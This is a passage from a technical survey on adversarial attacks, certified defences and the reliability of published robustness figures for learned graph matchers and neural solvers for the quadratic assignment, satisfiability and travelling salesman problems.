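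So the certified property is a yes-or-no fact about a set of matchings. With nine keypoints and a similarity threshold of 75%, the set contains the central matching and the 36 matchings that differ from it by one swap. A certificate could therefore hold even if an attack swaps an animal's left and right ears. With a threshold of 90%, the set contains only the central matching. The certificate applies to the votes over noisy copies, not to a single run of the original matcher.

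CR-OSRS changes the noise as well. Independent noise moves every keypoint in its own direction and can ruin the arrangement that the matcher depends on. CR-OSRS uses correlated noise, which lets related keypoints move together and preserves more of the shape. If Σ is the noise's covariance matrix, the same argument as before certifies every change δ for which

√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

The certified region is now an ellipsoid instead of a ball. Take two coordinates, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and compare independent noise with a correlation of 0.8:

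| Noise | p | Radius if both move together | Radius if they move apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlated | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Correlated | 0.99 | 1.56 | 0.52 |

If the gentler noise raises p to 0.99, the area of the region almost doubles. But the radius in the weakest direction still falls from 0.64 to 0.52, and an attacker can choose that direction.

Shao and colleagues search for the noise distribution that best combines a large certified region with accurate matching. They must fix the distribution before an attack happens. If it were chosen separately for every image pair, an altered pair could receive different noise, and the certificate for the original pair would no longer apply. CR-OSRS therefore needs a global choice, and they present their search as a global optimisation. They also train the matcher on noisy examples, with a regulariser that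 makes its answers more consistent.

Because no single radius describes an ellipsoid, they estimate its size by sampling and by computing radii for separate parts of the input. They report the best certified robustness on public benchmarks. For security, the region's smallest radius in any direction would be more informative than its volume, especially if reported with the share of matchings that are both certified and correct.

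### Algorithms with a proof instead of training

Neither kind of certificate shows whether a matcher has to be fragile. Mathematicians study that question using random graphs in which they know the true matching and can calculate how much of it any algorithm could recover.

*Robust random graph matching in Gaussian models via vector approximate message passing* (Li, 2025) studies two networks of n nodes in which every pair of nodes has a random weight from a normal distribution. The weights of corresponding pairs have correlation ρ. An adversary who can see everything picks a fraction ε of the nodes in each network and changes the weights between those nodes arbitrarily. Li proves that if ρ is a positive constant and ε = o(1/(log n)²⁰), a polynomial-time algorithm finds the entire true matching with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

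The adversary's nodes can be matched too, because they keep their original weights to every node the adversary doesn't control. If 100 users in a network of 10,000 collude to rewrite the links among themselves, each user's links to the other 9,900 are unchanged.

Many older algorithms lack this protection. *Robust Random Graph Matching in Dense Graphs via an Approximate Message Passing Type Algorithm* (Li, 2024), which contains the full proof, reports that spectral and degree-based methods seem to fail if someone plants a clique (a group of nodes that are all connected to each other) of about √n nodes in both graphs. In a network of 1,000,000 nodes where half of all possible edges exist, the clique would have 1,000 nodes and add about 250,000 edges, or one for every million existing edges.

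Li's algorithm first removes the rows and columns through which the corruption could have a disproportionate effect. It then guesses a few matching pairs and uses them to build feature vectors for all the other nodes over several rounds. The Hungarian algorithm matches these vectors, and a final step corrects the remaining errors. Li's algorithm isn't given correct starting pairs, so it tries every possible choice and keeps the matching with the best score.

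The theorem is of no practical use for networks of any realistic size. For n = 1,000,000, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, and 13.8²⁰ is about 6.4 × 10²². If the bound applied exactly, the adversary could control 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ nodes. The expression n/(log n)²⁰ doesn't reach 1 until n is about 10³⁹. The o(·) notation also describes only what happens as n grows without limit, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular network. The running time is impractical too, since guessing only two starting pairs in this way would take about 10²⁴ attempts at n = 1,000,000.

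The exponent 20 comes from the method of proof, and a sharper analysis might reduce it. The result shows that an efficient algorithm can resist corruption that would defeat the older ones, at least in very large and dense networks.

### Is fragility inherent in matching?

In *Robust Graph Matching when Nodes are Corrupt*, Ameen and Hajek (2023) let an adversary do more damage to each node. They form each of the two networks by keeping each edge of a random parent graph with probability s. The adversary then corrupts a fraction γ of nodes by replacing all their edges, including those to uncorrupted nodes.

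In Ameen and Hajek's weak model, the corrupt nodes and their new edges are random, as when a laboratory test gives meaningless results for certain proteins. No method can correctly match any positive fraction of these nodes, since nothing in the data links them to their partners. Ameen and Hajek analyse the k-core estimator, which looks for the largest matching in which every matched node shares at least k matched neighbours with its partner, and leaves the other nodes unmatched. If the networks have enough edges, it identifies the corrupt nodes and still matches all the others correctly.

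Having enough edges is a demanding condition for real data. With s = 0.9 and 10% of nodes corrupt in one network, the average node in a network the size of AS needs about 11.5 edges, roughly twice as many as it has in AS. With fewer edges, the estimator still matches all but a vanishing fraction of honest nodes, and those matches are correct. These results hold for very large random graphs, which AS is not, so the comparison is only a guide.

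The strong adversary sees the graphs first and chooses both the nodes and their new edges. It might swap the friend lists of two hacked accounts, so that the network looks as if nobody had been hacked and the two owners had exchanged accounts. Ameen and Hajek prove that no method can reliably tell which nodes it has matched correctly. If the adversary corrupts 10% of the nodes in one network, it can force any method that matches a positive fraction of nodes to get almost 5% of its matches wrong.

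Even so, much of the matching can survive. If only one network is corrupt and has enough edges, the matching with the most shared edges gets at least a fraction α of all nodes right whenever

γ < s(1 − α²)/4

With s = 0.9, this method can still match half of all nodes correctly when the adversary controls up to 16.9% of them. In a network of a million people, that is almost 169,000 hacked accounts, compared with less than one for Li's theorem. But the method requires finding the matching with the most shared edges, which is a QAP with no known efficient algorithm. Ameen and Hajek's simulations also suggest that common practical algorithms fall well short of these limits.

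Some fragility is inherent, because an attacker who replaces all of a node's edges destroys the information needed to match it. But in these models, errors on corrupt nodes don't have to spread to the rest of the network, so if they do spread, that is a weakness of the matching method. It is still unknown whether the same is true of sparse real networks, which have many near-identical nodes.

Learned matchers could also leave doubtful nodes unmatched, as the k-core estimator does. Hits@1 doesn't reward this, because it scores a missing match the same as a wrong one. For someone merging patient records or user accounts, however, a missing match is usually much less harmful than a wrong one.

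### A certificate is not the same as security

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often overlook this difference. Its example is a classifier that always returns the same class, which qualifies for a certificate on every input though it has learned nothing. A matcher that always returned the same random pairing of keypoints would be equally stable, and would get an average of one keypoint right per image.

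An altered input can also be certified. If an attacker changes a photograph until 90% of its noisy copies give the same wrong matching, smoothing with σ = 0.5 assigns that matching a radius of 0.64, the same as for a correct one. A user who sees only the altered photograph can't tell the two cases apart. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where no change will succeed, which narrows the search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

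Certificates are still useful on a labelled test set, where the share of matches that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the budget. Failed attacks cannot establish such a bound, however many are tried. Certificates are therefore good for comparing matchers before deployment, but they offer much less protection once a matcher is running on inputs of unknown origin.

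A certificate also holds only within its perturbation budget. One for small pixel changes doesn't cover a rotated photograph, and one for small keypoint shifts doesn't cover changes to the pixels.

### Could a certificate cover poisoned networks?

All the certificates for learned models above assume that the attack comes after training, an assumption that suits photographs better than network alignment. Some certificates for node classification do cover changes to the training graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced one for changes to edges, nodes and node features. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced ST-GPA, which covers changes to edges and labels.

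ST-GPA divides the edges into k groups, trains a separate neural network on each group, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. Adding or deleting one edge affects only one group and so changes at most one vote. If 35 of 50 networks predict one class and 15 predict another, nine edge changes can't change the winning class, even if each moves a vote from the first class to the second.

Dividing the graph leaves each network with very few edges. On Cora-ML, a graph of machine learning papers, hardly any edges remained within the groups when there were more than 50 of them. Dividing the labels caused similar damage, and with 80 groups accuracy fell from about 79% to about 40%. To compensate, ST-GPA predicts missing edges and labels within each group. Each prediction uses only its own group's data, so a poisoned edge still can't affect the other votes. Gosch and colleagues report much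 stronger guarantees than with simple division, and competitive accuracy on clean data.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for network alignment, and the method would not transfer easily. ST-GPA assigns each edge to a group according to the features of its two nodes. If the nodes had no features and there were 50 groups, only about one edge in 50 would land in the same group as its counterpart in the other network, so the networks would have almost no common structure to match. Dividing only one network would avoid this, but the other would be unprotected.

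The budget is a bigger obstacle, because with k groups no certificate can cover more than k/2 changes. GMA's budget of 5% amounts to 1,559 edges on the first AS network, so a certificate would need at least 3,118 groups with about ten edges each. Dividing the known matches instead of the edges looks more feasible. Training on 10% of the known AS pairs means using 646 pairs, or about 13 for each of 50 groups, and every group could keep both networks whole. Such a certificate would protect against false training pairs, but not against the edge changes that GMA makes.

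## Do learned quadratic assignment solvers fail in the same way?

The attacks described so far target matchers. There appears to be no published adversarial attack on a learned solver for pure QAP instances, such as facility layouts, where changing the input can change the optimum. NGMv2 solves a QAP internally, but the published attacks on it were evaluated by how many keypoints it matched correctly, not by how far its matchings fell short of the best score for the altered affinity matrix.

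The closest evidence comes from attacks on solvers for other hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem, which is a special case of the QAP.

### How good are the solvers without an attack?

Most learned QAP solvers are far from optimal even on clean instances. The best mean gap for a learned solver in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* was 26.4%. The paper's own solver came within 2.4% of the reference cost on one class of instances but exceeded it by 127.6% on another. Robust tabu search, a method from 1991, had a mean gap of 0.04% after one second. It repeatedly swaps two facilities and temporarily rules out reversing recent swaps, which helps it leave layouts that no single swap can improve.

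PLMA is a striking exception among the learned solvers. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve the Quadratic Assignment Problem with Warm-Started MCMC Finetuning*, combine a neural network with a random search. The network reads the flows and distances and produces a table φ, which scores every placement of a facility at a location. The table gives each permutation π a probability:

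P(π) ∝ exp( Σ φ(i, π(i)) )

PLMA samples from this distribution by a random walk. At each step it proposes to swap two facilities. It accepts the swap if the total score rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability exp(Δ), where Δ is the (negative) change in score. Only four entries of the table affect Δ, so a step takes the same time for 20 facilities as for 500. A short local search then improves each sampled layout according to its real cost, and training raises the probability of samples that lead to low-cost layouts.

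PLMA also keeps training on the instance it is solving. Each round starts from the best layouts of the previous round, searches near them with short walks, and updates the network. On uniformly random instances with 100 facilities, the pretrained network's layouts had an objective value 2.29% worse than those from a long run of tabu search. After 200 rounds, the difference was 0.00%.

The table shows average gaps in per cent. BMA combines a genetic algorithm with local search, IPFP is an older iterative method often used for graph matching, and SAWT is a learned solver. The Taixxeyy instances are a separate collection designed to be hard for local search. The last column averages the worst of ten runs on each instance.

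| Solver | QAPLIB | Taixxeyy | Taixxeyy, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAWT | 37.82 | – | – |
| IPFP | 2.15 | 23.87 | 33.73 |
| Robust tabu search | 0.11 | 81.01 | 285.64 |
| BMA | 0.07 | 12.30 | 17.87 |
| PLMA | 0.06 | 2.56 | 3.84 |

SAWT's average gap was 26.8% in the other comparison, which excluded instances with more than 64 facilities, so gaps from different papers are hard to compare.

Of the test sets in these results, Taixxeyy is the closest to an adversarial test, because it exploits a known weakness of a family of algorithms. Tabu search looks nearly perfect on QAPLIB but fails badly on Taixxeyy. PLMA does far better, although its gap grows to 9.09% on the largest instances, which have 175 facilities. But nobody designed these instances to defeat PLMA, so its success on them is weak evidence of how it would handle an attack aimed at its own weaknesses. Pan and colleagues use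 "robust" to mean that PLMA gives consistently good results on this collection and across repeated runs.

An attacker could use gradients to find flows for which PLMA's pretrained network gives bad scores, but the extra training rounds might repair the damage. Pan and colleagues also started PLMA from a randomly initialised network, which roughly matches the effect of a very successful attack on the pretrained scores. On uniformly random instances, this version nearly caught up with the pretrained one after enough rounds, so such an attack might only slow PLMA down. On Taixxeyy, it never reached good solutions, so the damage there could last.

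### Changing an instance without losing the answer

For two problems, Geisler and colleagues found changes after which the attacker still knows the correct answer.

One is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as (a or b or not c) and (a or c). The entries in a clause are called literals, and every clause must contain at least one that is true. Suppose the attacker knows that the formula holds when a and c are true and b is false. The attacker can then add and delete literals as long as each clause keeps one that is true under these values. For instance, the attacker can replace (a or c) with (b or c), because c is true.

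Deleting literals from the clauses of an unsatisfiable formula leaves it unsatisfiable, provided no clause becomes empty, because each shortened clause has fewer ways to be true. Adding clauses also leaves it unsatisfiable, because the original clauses already cannot all be true at once.

The other problem is the travelling salesman problem, where the attacker adds cities. Inserting a new city Z between neighbours P and Q on a tour lengthens it by the detour

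d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

If this detour is shorter than the one for any other pair of cities, the best new tour is the old optimal tour with Z inserted between P and Q. Removing Z from any new tour leaves a tour at least as long as the old optimum, and the detour through Z was at least as long as the shortest one. No new tour can therefore be shorter than the old optimum plus the shortest detour.

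Geisler and colleagues used the rules for formulas to attack NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula is satisfiable. Changing up to 5% of the literals in satisfiable formulas reduced its accuracy on them to below 20%, and changing just 0.2% reduced it to below 50%. Random changes within the same range had little effect. Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals caused wrong predictions in about 30% of cases. A plausible reason is that NeuroSAT predicts "satisfiable" only when it finds a solution, and unsatisfiable formulas have none.

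The damage to ConvTSP, a network that predicts whole tours, was much smaller. Five added cities raised its optimality gap above 2% on instances that started with 20 cities. This result is more relevant to QAP solvers, which also return a permutation with an objective value. Unlike a wrong yes-or-no answer, a slightly worse tour or layout may still be useful.

However, the attack on ConvTSP may not have been the strongest possible. Geisler's team found it hard to backpropagate through the step that turns predicted edges into a tour, so they maximised the error in the edges instead. But a tour can use many wrong edges and still be nearly as short as the best one.

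### Can a solver be both accurate and robust?

Geisler and colleagues argue that a solver can be both accurate and robust. An altered instance is just another instance with a definite answer, so a solver that is right on every instance makes no errors with or without an attack. A solver with the lowest possible error under attack must therefore also have the lowest possible error on unaltered instances, and training for robustness doesn't push it towards wrong answers.

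Adversarial training can make an image classifier less accurate on unaltered images. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn a blurred 3 into an 8, the altered image keeps the label 3, and a network trained to predict that label becomes less accurate on real images of 8s.

The argument proves that a perfect solver would have no trade-off, but not that anyone can train one. If a neural network that runs in polynomial time were right on every instance of an NP-hard problem, P would equal NP. Practical solvers will probably make mistakes on some instances, and training on attacked instances could merely move those mistakes to others.

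Adversarial training helped a little when Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more epochs with some attacked formulas included. On formulas with 10 to 40 variables, accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 54.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 89.1% to 89.6%. On formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the gains were 5.0 and 1.6 points. Average accuracy on SATLIB, an outside collection, fell from 66.1% to 63.7%, but results there varied by several points between training runs. There is therefore no clear trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but most of the weakness to attack remains.

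### Attacks without gradients or known optima

Many solvers have no gradients, and the optimum is unknown for large instances. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes ROCO, a method that needs neither. ROCO makes only changes that cannot make the optimum worse, such as removing a constraint or halving the distance between two cities. If the solver's answer gets worse, its gap from the optimum must therefore have grown. A separate neural network learns by trial and error which edges to change, and its reward is how much worse the solver's answer becomes.

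The table shows the percentage by which this attack lengthened the tours of four solvers. In this version of the travelling salesman problem, the distance from one city to another may differ from the distance back. The attacker could halve up to 20 distances. Nearest neighbour and furthest insertion are simple rules for building a tour, LKH3 is a highly developed local search, and MatNet is a neural network.

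| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 12.9 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Furthest insertion | 8.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| MatNet | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| LKH3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The learned solver was much more robust than the simple rules but clearly less robust than LKH3. So being learned doesn't make a solver unusually fragile here, although searching for improvements seems to protect solvers.

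These percentages understate how much the gaps grew, because halving distances often shortens the optimal tour. When Lu and colleagues halved random distances on the 20-city instances, LKH3's tours became 2.7% shorter. If an attack shortens the optimal tour by 2% and lengthens the solver's tour by 2%, the gap between them grows by about 4 percentage points, but the table would show only 2%.

The best-known result, in which the commercial solver Gurobi lost more than 20% of its solution quality, is an extreme case. The task was to choose sets that cover as much weight as possible in "black" elements without covering too many "white" ones. The attack lowered the covered weight from 18.89 to 14.27, or by 24%, on the smallest of three instance sizes, and by about 12% on each of the larger two. On ordinary maximum coverage, where the only limit is the number of sets, Gurobi lost between 1.1% and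 1.5%.

Gurobi also had a time limit of one to five seconds on the harder task. Without a limit, it took much longer on attacked instances than on clean ones, but an exact solver does eventually find the optimum. A user could therefore respond to this attack by allowing more time, whereas the attack on NeuroSAT makes the network give a wrong answer.

A user who has already solved the original instance can defend against these attacks with even less computation, by comparing the old solution with the new one and keeping the better of the two. Halving a distance or removing a constraint can't raise the old solution's objective value or make it infeasible, so the final value never rises and no attack can succeed by ROCO's definition. This defence wouldn't help with an altered instance that arrives without its original.

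*Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) uses several cooperating networks to defend against ROCO's attacks. The networks are trained on instances that fool individual networks and on instances aimed at the whole group. A group could help because a user can run every network and keep the shortest tour, so an attacker has to fool them all.

### Solvers with several objectives

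Some solvers balance competing goals, such as travel time and fuel. They take a preference as input, for example 70% time and 30% fuel, and produce a different solution for each preference. In *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack these solvers one preference at a time by following the gradient of the training loss for three steps.

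Their quality measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a set of solutions matches or beats. On attacked knapsack instances with 100 items and two objectives, the hypervolume of the neural solver PMOCO was 7.09% below that of a classical method. The gap for another neural solver, EMNH, was 4.32% on vehicle routing with 100 nodes.

These gaps are less informative than those for ConvTSP because the classical method isn't guaranteed to find the best set of solutions. In tests on clustered routing instances, one defended network beat the classical reference by 2.23%. The attack also doesn't explicitly limit how far an instance can move from the original. After each step, it rescales the input to fit the permitted range, so it is better described as generating hard instances than as testing small changes.

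The defence trains the solver on a mixture of clean and attacked instances and concentrates on preferences for which the solver does badly. It improved all four networks on clustered instances of every size tested. Liu and colleagues did not run new attacks on the defended networks in the main defence tests, so the results show better performance on unfamiliar instances but not whether a new attack would succeed.

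### A possible test for QAP solvers

The same ideas carry over to the QAP. The following is an illustration, with no published experiment behind it. Suppose the task is to minimise flow times distance, all distances are at least zero, and each pair of facilities counts once. If the attacker lowers the flow between facilities r and s by t, the cost of every layout π falls by

t · D(π(r), π(s))

This amount is never negative, so the old optimal layout's objective value does not rise. The new optimum therefore can't be higher than the old one, which satisfies ROCO's rule.

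Suppose the optimal layout places r and s at the largest distance in the table, D_max. Its cost falls by t · D_max, and no other layout's cost can fall by more, so it stays optimal and the attacker knows the new optimum exactly.

For example, three locations lie on a line. Locations 1 and 2 are 1 unit apart, locations 2 and 3 are 2 units apart, and locations 1 and 3 are 3 units apart. The flows are 6 between facilities A and B, 4 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. The table shows the cost of all six layouts before and after two different changes.

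| Locations of A, B, C | Original | A–C flow cut to 1 | A–B flow cut to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 19 | 16 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 26 | 24 | 17 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 28 | 27 | 19 |

The original optimal layout places A and C at the largest distance, so it stays optimal when the flow between them is cut. It places A and B only 1 apart, and cutting the flow between them makes another layout optimal. The optimal cost necessarily falls in both cases.

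Knowing the exact optimum reveals failures that ROCO's rule misses. If a solver returns the layout 2, 1, 3 both before and after the cut to the A–C flow, the layout's cost falls from 22 to 20, so ROCO would record no successful attack. But the optimum falls from 20 to 17, so the layout's gap to the optimum grows from 10% to 17.6%.

The attacker needs a proved optimum to start from, and few pairs may qualify. On a five-by-six grid with Manhattan distances, only the two pairs of opposite corners are at the largest distance. A good layout also tends to place facilities with little flow between them at opposite corners, so there is little flow to cut.

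Raising flows allows more changes. If the optimal layout places two facilities at the smallest distance, raising the flow between them adds at least as much to every other layout's cost, and more if that layout places them further apart. The old layout therefore stays optimal again, and 49 of the grid's 435 pairs are at the smallest distance. This change raises the optimum by a known amount, which breaks ROCO's rule but still allows an exact measurement.

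Neither of the optimum-preserving changes can shrink the gap in objective value between the optimal layout and any other. A solver that fails after such a change therefore has a clear defect. Success would be much weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker would most like to use instances where another layout is almost as good as the optimal one, and these changes cannot create them.

A solver can also be tested without knowing the best layout, by adding the same number to every flow. This raises the cost of every layout by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. PLMA subtracts the average from each matrix before passing it to its network, and its search uses only cost differences, so the change should not affect it. A solver without such safeguards could return a worse layout for essentially the same problem.

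## How far can the published robustness figures be trusted?

Two papers disagree on how well DGMC matches the autonomous systems (AS) networks after GMA has changed 5% of the edges. Zhang and colleagues, who designed GMA, found that DGMC matched 45.1% of test nodes correctly. Ren and colleagues, who designed the defence IDRGM, reported 1.3%. The papers share five authors, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

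### Why do the two results for DGMC differ?

| | GMA study | IDRGM study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks matched together | 2 | 3 |
| Known matches | 6,462 | 7,943 |
| Matches used for training | 646 (10%) | 2,383 (30%) |
| Measure | 100% minus mismatching rate | Hits@1 |
| DGMC after random changes | 62.4% | 1.7% |
| DGMC after GMA | 45.1% | 1.3% |

The attack can't be the main cause of the gap, because the gap is even wider under random changes. The amount of training data can't be the main cause either, because DGMC did far worse in the study that trained it on nearly four times as many matches. The two measures are equal for any method that matches each node to its top-ranked candidate.

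The third network might explain part of the gap, because a match may count only if the method pairs the node correctly between all three networks. If each of the three pairings succeeded 62.4% of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed 24.3% of the time, which is still far above 1.7%.

The lists of known matches also differ. The first two AS networks have the same numbers of nodes and edges in both studies. Any node with a partner in all three networks must have one in the first two, so the list for three networks should be shorter. It is longer by 1,481 matches, so the two studies selected their matches differently. But this can't fully explain the different scores, because both studies used 4,000 matches on DBLP, where DGMC scored 19.3% after GMA in one and 0.9% in the other.

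The most likely remaining cause is how each team ran DGMC. DGMC needs a starting vector for every node, but these networks supply only edges, so the experimenter must choose the vectors. A poor choice, too little training or too few candidates per node could ruin the result. A score of 1.3% is about 72 correct matches out of 5,560, whereas random guessing would produce fewer than one, so DGMC had learned only a little.

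This matters for IDRGM because its main claim is that it beats its rivals. If Zhang and colleagues' figure is right, DGMC scored higher than IDRGM's 32.1% with no defence and about a quarter of the training matches, although matching two networks is probably easier than matching three.

### When random changes do more harm than an attack

An attacker can always use random changes, so a competent attack should do at least as much harm as random changes of the same size. In Ren and colleagues' results, attacks often do less harm than that. The table shows Hits@1 on AS, in per cent, for four methods that scored higher under GMA than under random changes.

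| Method | Random changes | NEA | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL | 4.7 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| CONE-Align | 10.2 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| BCOP | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| IDRGM | 30.7 | 31.3 | 32.1 |

Across nine methods and three sets of networks, GMA did less harm than random changes in seven of 27 cases and the same harm in one. It did less harm than NEA in 14 cases, although NEA was not designed for matching. On average, GMA lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than random changes did, compared with 13.6 points in the original GMA study.

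Some of these differences may be noise. Ren and colleagues' table gives no standard deviations, and a gap of one point could easily arise by chance. Attacks also have little room to lower the scores of methods that are already at about 2%, but leaving out the two weakest, DGMC and MOANA, raises GMA's average advantage only to 1.9 points.

A better explanation is that the attacks were poorly suited to the methods. GMA follows the gradient of a particular matcher's loss, and Ren and colleagues ran both GMA and NEA with default settings. REGAL and CONE-Align don't learn from known matches, so an attack on a learned mapping between known pairs may not affect them. The same would happen if the team altered the networks once, using one matcher, and reused them for all nine.

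Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst attack, and that limit is of very little use if the attack is weaker than random noise. On AS, IDRGM scored 32.1% under GMA but 30.7% under random changes, its lowest score there, so the GMA figure is not evidence that it withstands targeted attacks on AS. IDRGM still leads its rivals when methods are compared by their lowest scores, since the best rival's lowest was 23.3%.

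### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Computer vision researchers adopted such attacks as their standard test after several well-regarded defences failed against them. Graph researchers were slower to do so. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences, nearly all of which had been tested only against fixed attacks. Before running any experiments, they chose seven of these defences, and they designed an adaptive attack for each. All seven were less robust than reported, and most were little or no better than an undefended network.

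GCN-SVD, one of the seven, is an example. Ordinary attacks waste their allowed changes on edges that the defence filters out, and the filter makes the gradients unstable. To compute gradients, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter with a simple estimate of how much of each changed edge would survive it. They then tested the resulting attack on the complete defence, and accuracy on the Cora-ML graph fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

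*GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. Most defences rely on a property that separates an attacker's edges from real ones, such as a link between dissimilar nodes, and an attacker who knows the property can restrict the attack to edges that look normal. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026), hardening the layer that maps different kinds of graphs into one space also failed against an adaptive attacker, although the altered inputs were detectable.

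Many researchers still test defences only against fixed attacks. In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features and surroundings, and they test it with four existing attacks. In their comparison, GCN-SVD keeps an accuracy of 81.6% on Cora-ML after one of these attacks has changed 5% of edges. The settings differ from those of Mujkanovic and colleagues, but the 81.6% alone would give a misleading picture of GCN-SVD.

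Even an adaptive attack can be far from the worst case if it relies on gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one edge, while a real attack adds or deletes whole edges, often many at once. Two changes that each lower a model's loss on their own can raise it together. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. Each candidate attack is a list of edges to change. The search measures the model's accuracy under each candidate, keeps those that lower it most, combines parts of them into new lists, and swaps in some random edges.

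The table shows the accuracy of a standard graph network on Cora-ML after this search and after PRBCD, a leading gradient attack.

| Edges changed | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |

Across all experiments, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 points more than the best earlier attack. EvA helps most when changes interact. In attacks on single nodes, PRBCD did better with a budget of one edge and EvA with two or more. With up to ten changes, PRBCD failed to fool the network on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

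These results concern node classification, and nobody appears to have run an equivalent search against a learned matcher, so the 11 points can't be used to correct GMA's results. But GMA and SSPGD also depend on gradients, so their results may considerably understate the possible damage.

### Which matching defences faced an adaptive attack?

| Defence | Published tests | Did an attack take the defence into account? |
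|---|---|---|
| ASAR-GM | FGSM, PGD and C&W on the defended network, transferred MI-FGSM | Largely |
| IDRGM | Random changes, NEA, GMA | No |
| RNA | Random changes, GMA, LowBlow | No |
| ERNN | Random changes, NEA, GMA | Not in the main tests |
| COMMON | Misplaced keypoints in training data | No |
| GAlign, RANA | Random damage, false edges | No |
| CR-OSRS | A certificate | The proof covers every attacker within the certified region |

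Among the trained defences, ASAR-GM has the best evidence for its robustness. Adversarial training adds no filter to get around, so an attack that follows the defended network's own gradients already accounts for most of the defence. The supplement to *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* applies a published list of checks for hidden gradients. One check is that direct attacks should do more harm than transferred ones. ASAR-GM passes it, because the direct combined attack lowered its accuracy more than the transferred images did.

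The C&W attack probably did not move the keypoints. The network trained only on attacked pixels did far better under C&W than under the combined attack, which would be hard to explain if C&W had moved keypoints too. So ASAR-GM has apparently not been tested against an attack that both uses the most damaging loss function and moves the keypoints.

The other gap is that all these attacks use gradients, which can't show when moving a keypoint will change the graph's edges. An evolutionary search would suit this problem well because there are so few coordinates. Its objective should probably be the difference in score between the correct matching and its closest rival, rather than plain accuracy. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy gives a search too little guidance when it targets a single node, and the same problem probably applies with only nine keypoints.

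RNA's results warrant caution for different reasons. The three general cleaning methods it beat, GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN, are among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked successfully, so beating them under fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. RNA's cleaner also learns to reproduce original, unattacked rows. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that a model can appear perfectly robust by memorising the clean graph, so a fair test would use networks that the cleaner has never seen.

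CR-OSRS's proof holds without an adaptive test, but an attacker could still make its certificates less useful. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked a smoothed node classifier so that fewer of its answers qualified for a certificate. Its ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, so a user who checked only that would not have noticed the attack.

### Who produced the figures?

Much of the evidence comes from two groups. Yang Zhou's group at Auburn University produced GMA, the knowledge graph attack EAA, and the defences IDRGM, RNA and ERNN. In visual graph matching, Junchi Yan co-authored PCA-GM, CIE and NGMv2, and also the study that attacks all three and introduces ASAR-GM. Researchers who know a network well are likely to run it properly, but they also choose the attacks used to test their own defence.

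The general finding that attackers can disrupt network alignment has wider support. Jiang and colleagues, mostly based at Sichuan University, showed it using fake accounts, and they describe two other attacks that remove well-chosen links. None of this confirms GMA's specific figures. The closest thing to a replication is the IDRGM study, which came from the same group and reports different results. For ASAR-GM, Lin and colleagues compared only clean accuracy.

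Outside checks would be easier if more researchers released their code. In 2021, Ren and colleagues knew of no open-source defence for graph matching to compare with IDRGM. Work on node classifiers sets a better example. Fan and colleagues released their code and data, and Mujkanovic and colleagues collected the altered graphs from their attacks so that others can use them as a first test of a new defence.

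### A test that would make the figures comparable

No standard test for attacked matchers exists yet. The following steps would address the problems above.

1. **Fix the data.** Publish the networks, the known matches and the training split, and rank every test node's partner against all nodes in the other network. A method that can match three networks should also report its results on two.

2. **Check the rivals before attacking them.** Each method should first come close to its published accuracy on clean data. DGMC would probably have failed this check in the IDRGM study, and the team could have corrected the set-up.

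3. **Repeat the random changes.** *T-GAE* (2023) reports the mean and standard deviation over ten randomly altered copies of each graph. Its method gives every existing and missing edge the same chance of changing, however. On the first AS network, a 5% budget of 1,559 changes would then include fewer than one deletion on average, because nearly all possible edges are missing. Ren and colleagues instead split random changes evenly between additions and deletions. The random baseline should use the same mix as the attack it is compared with.

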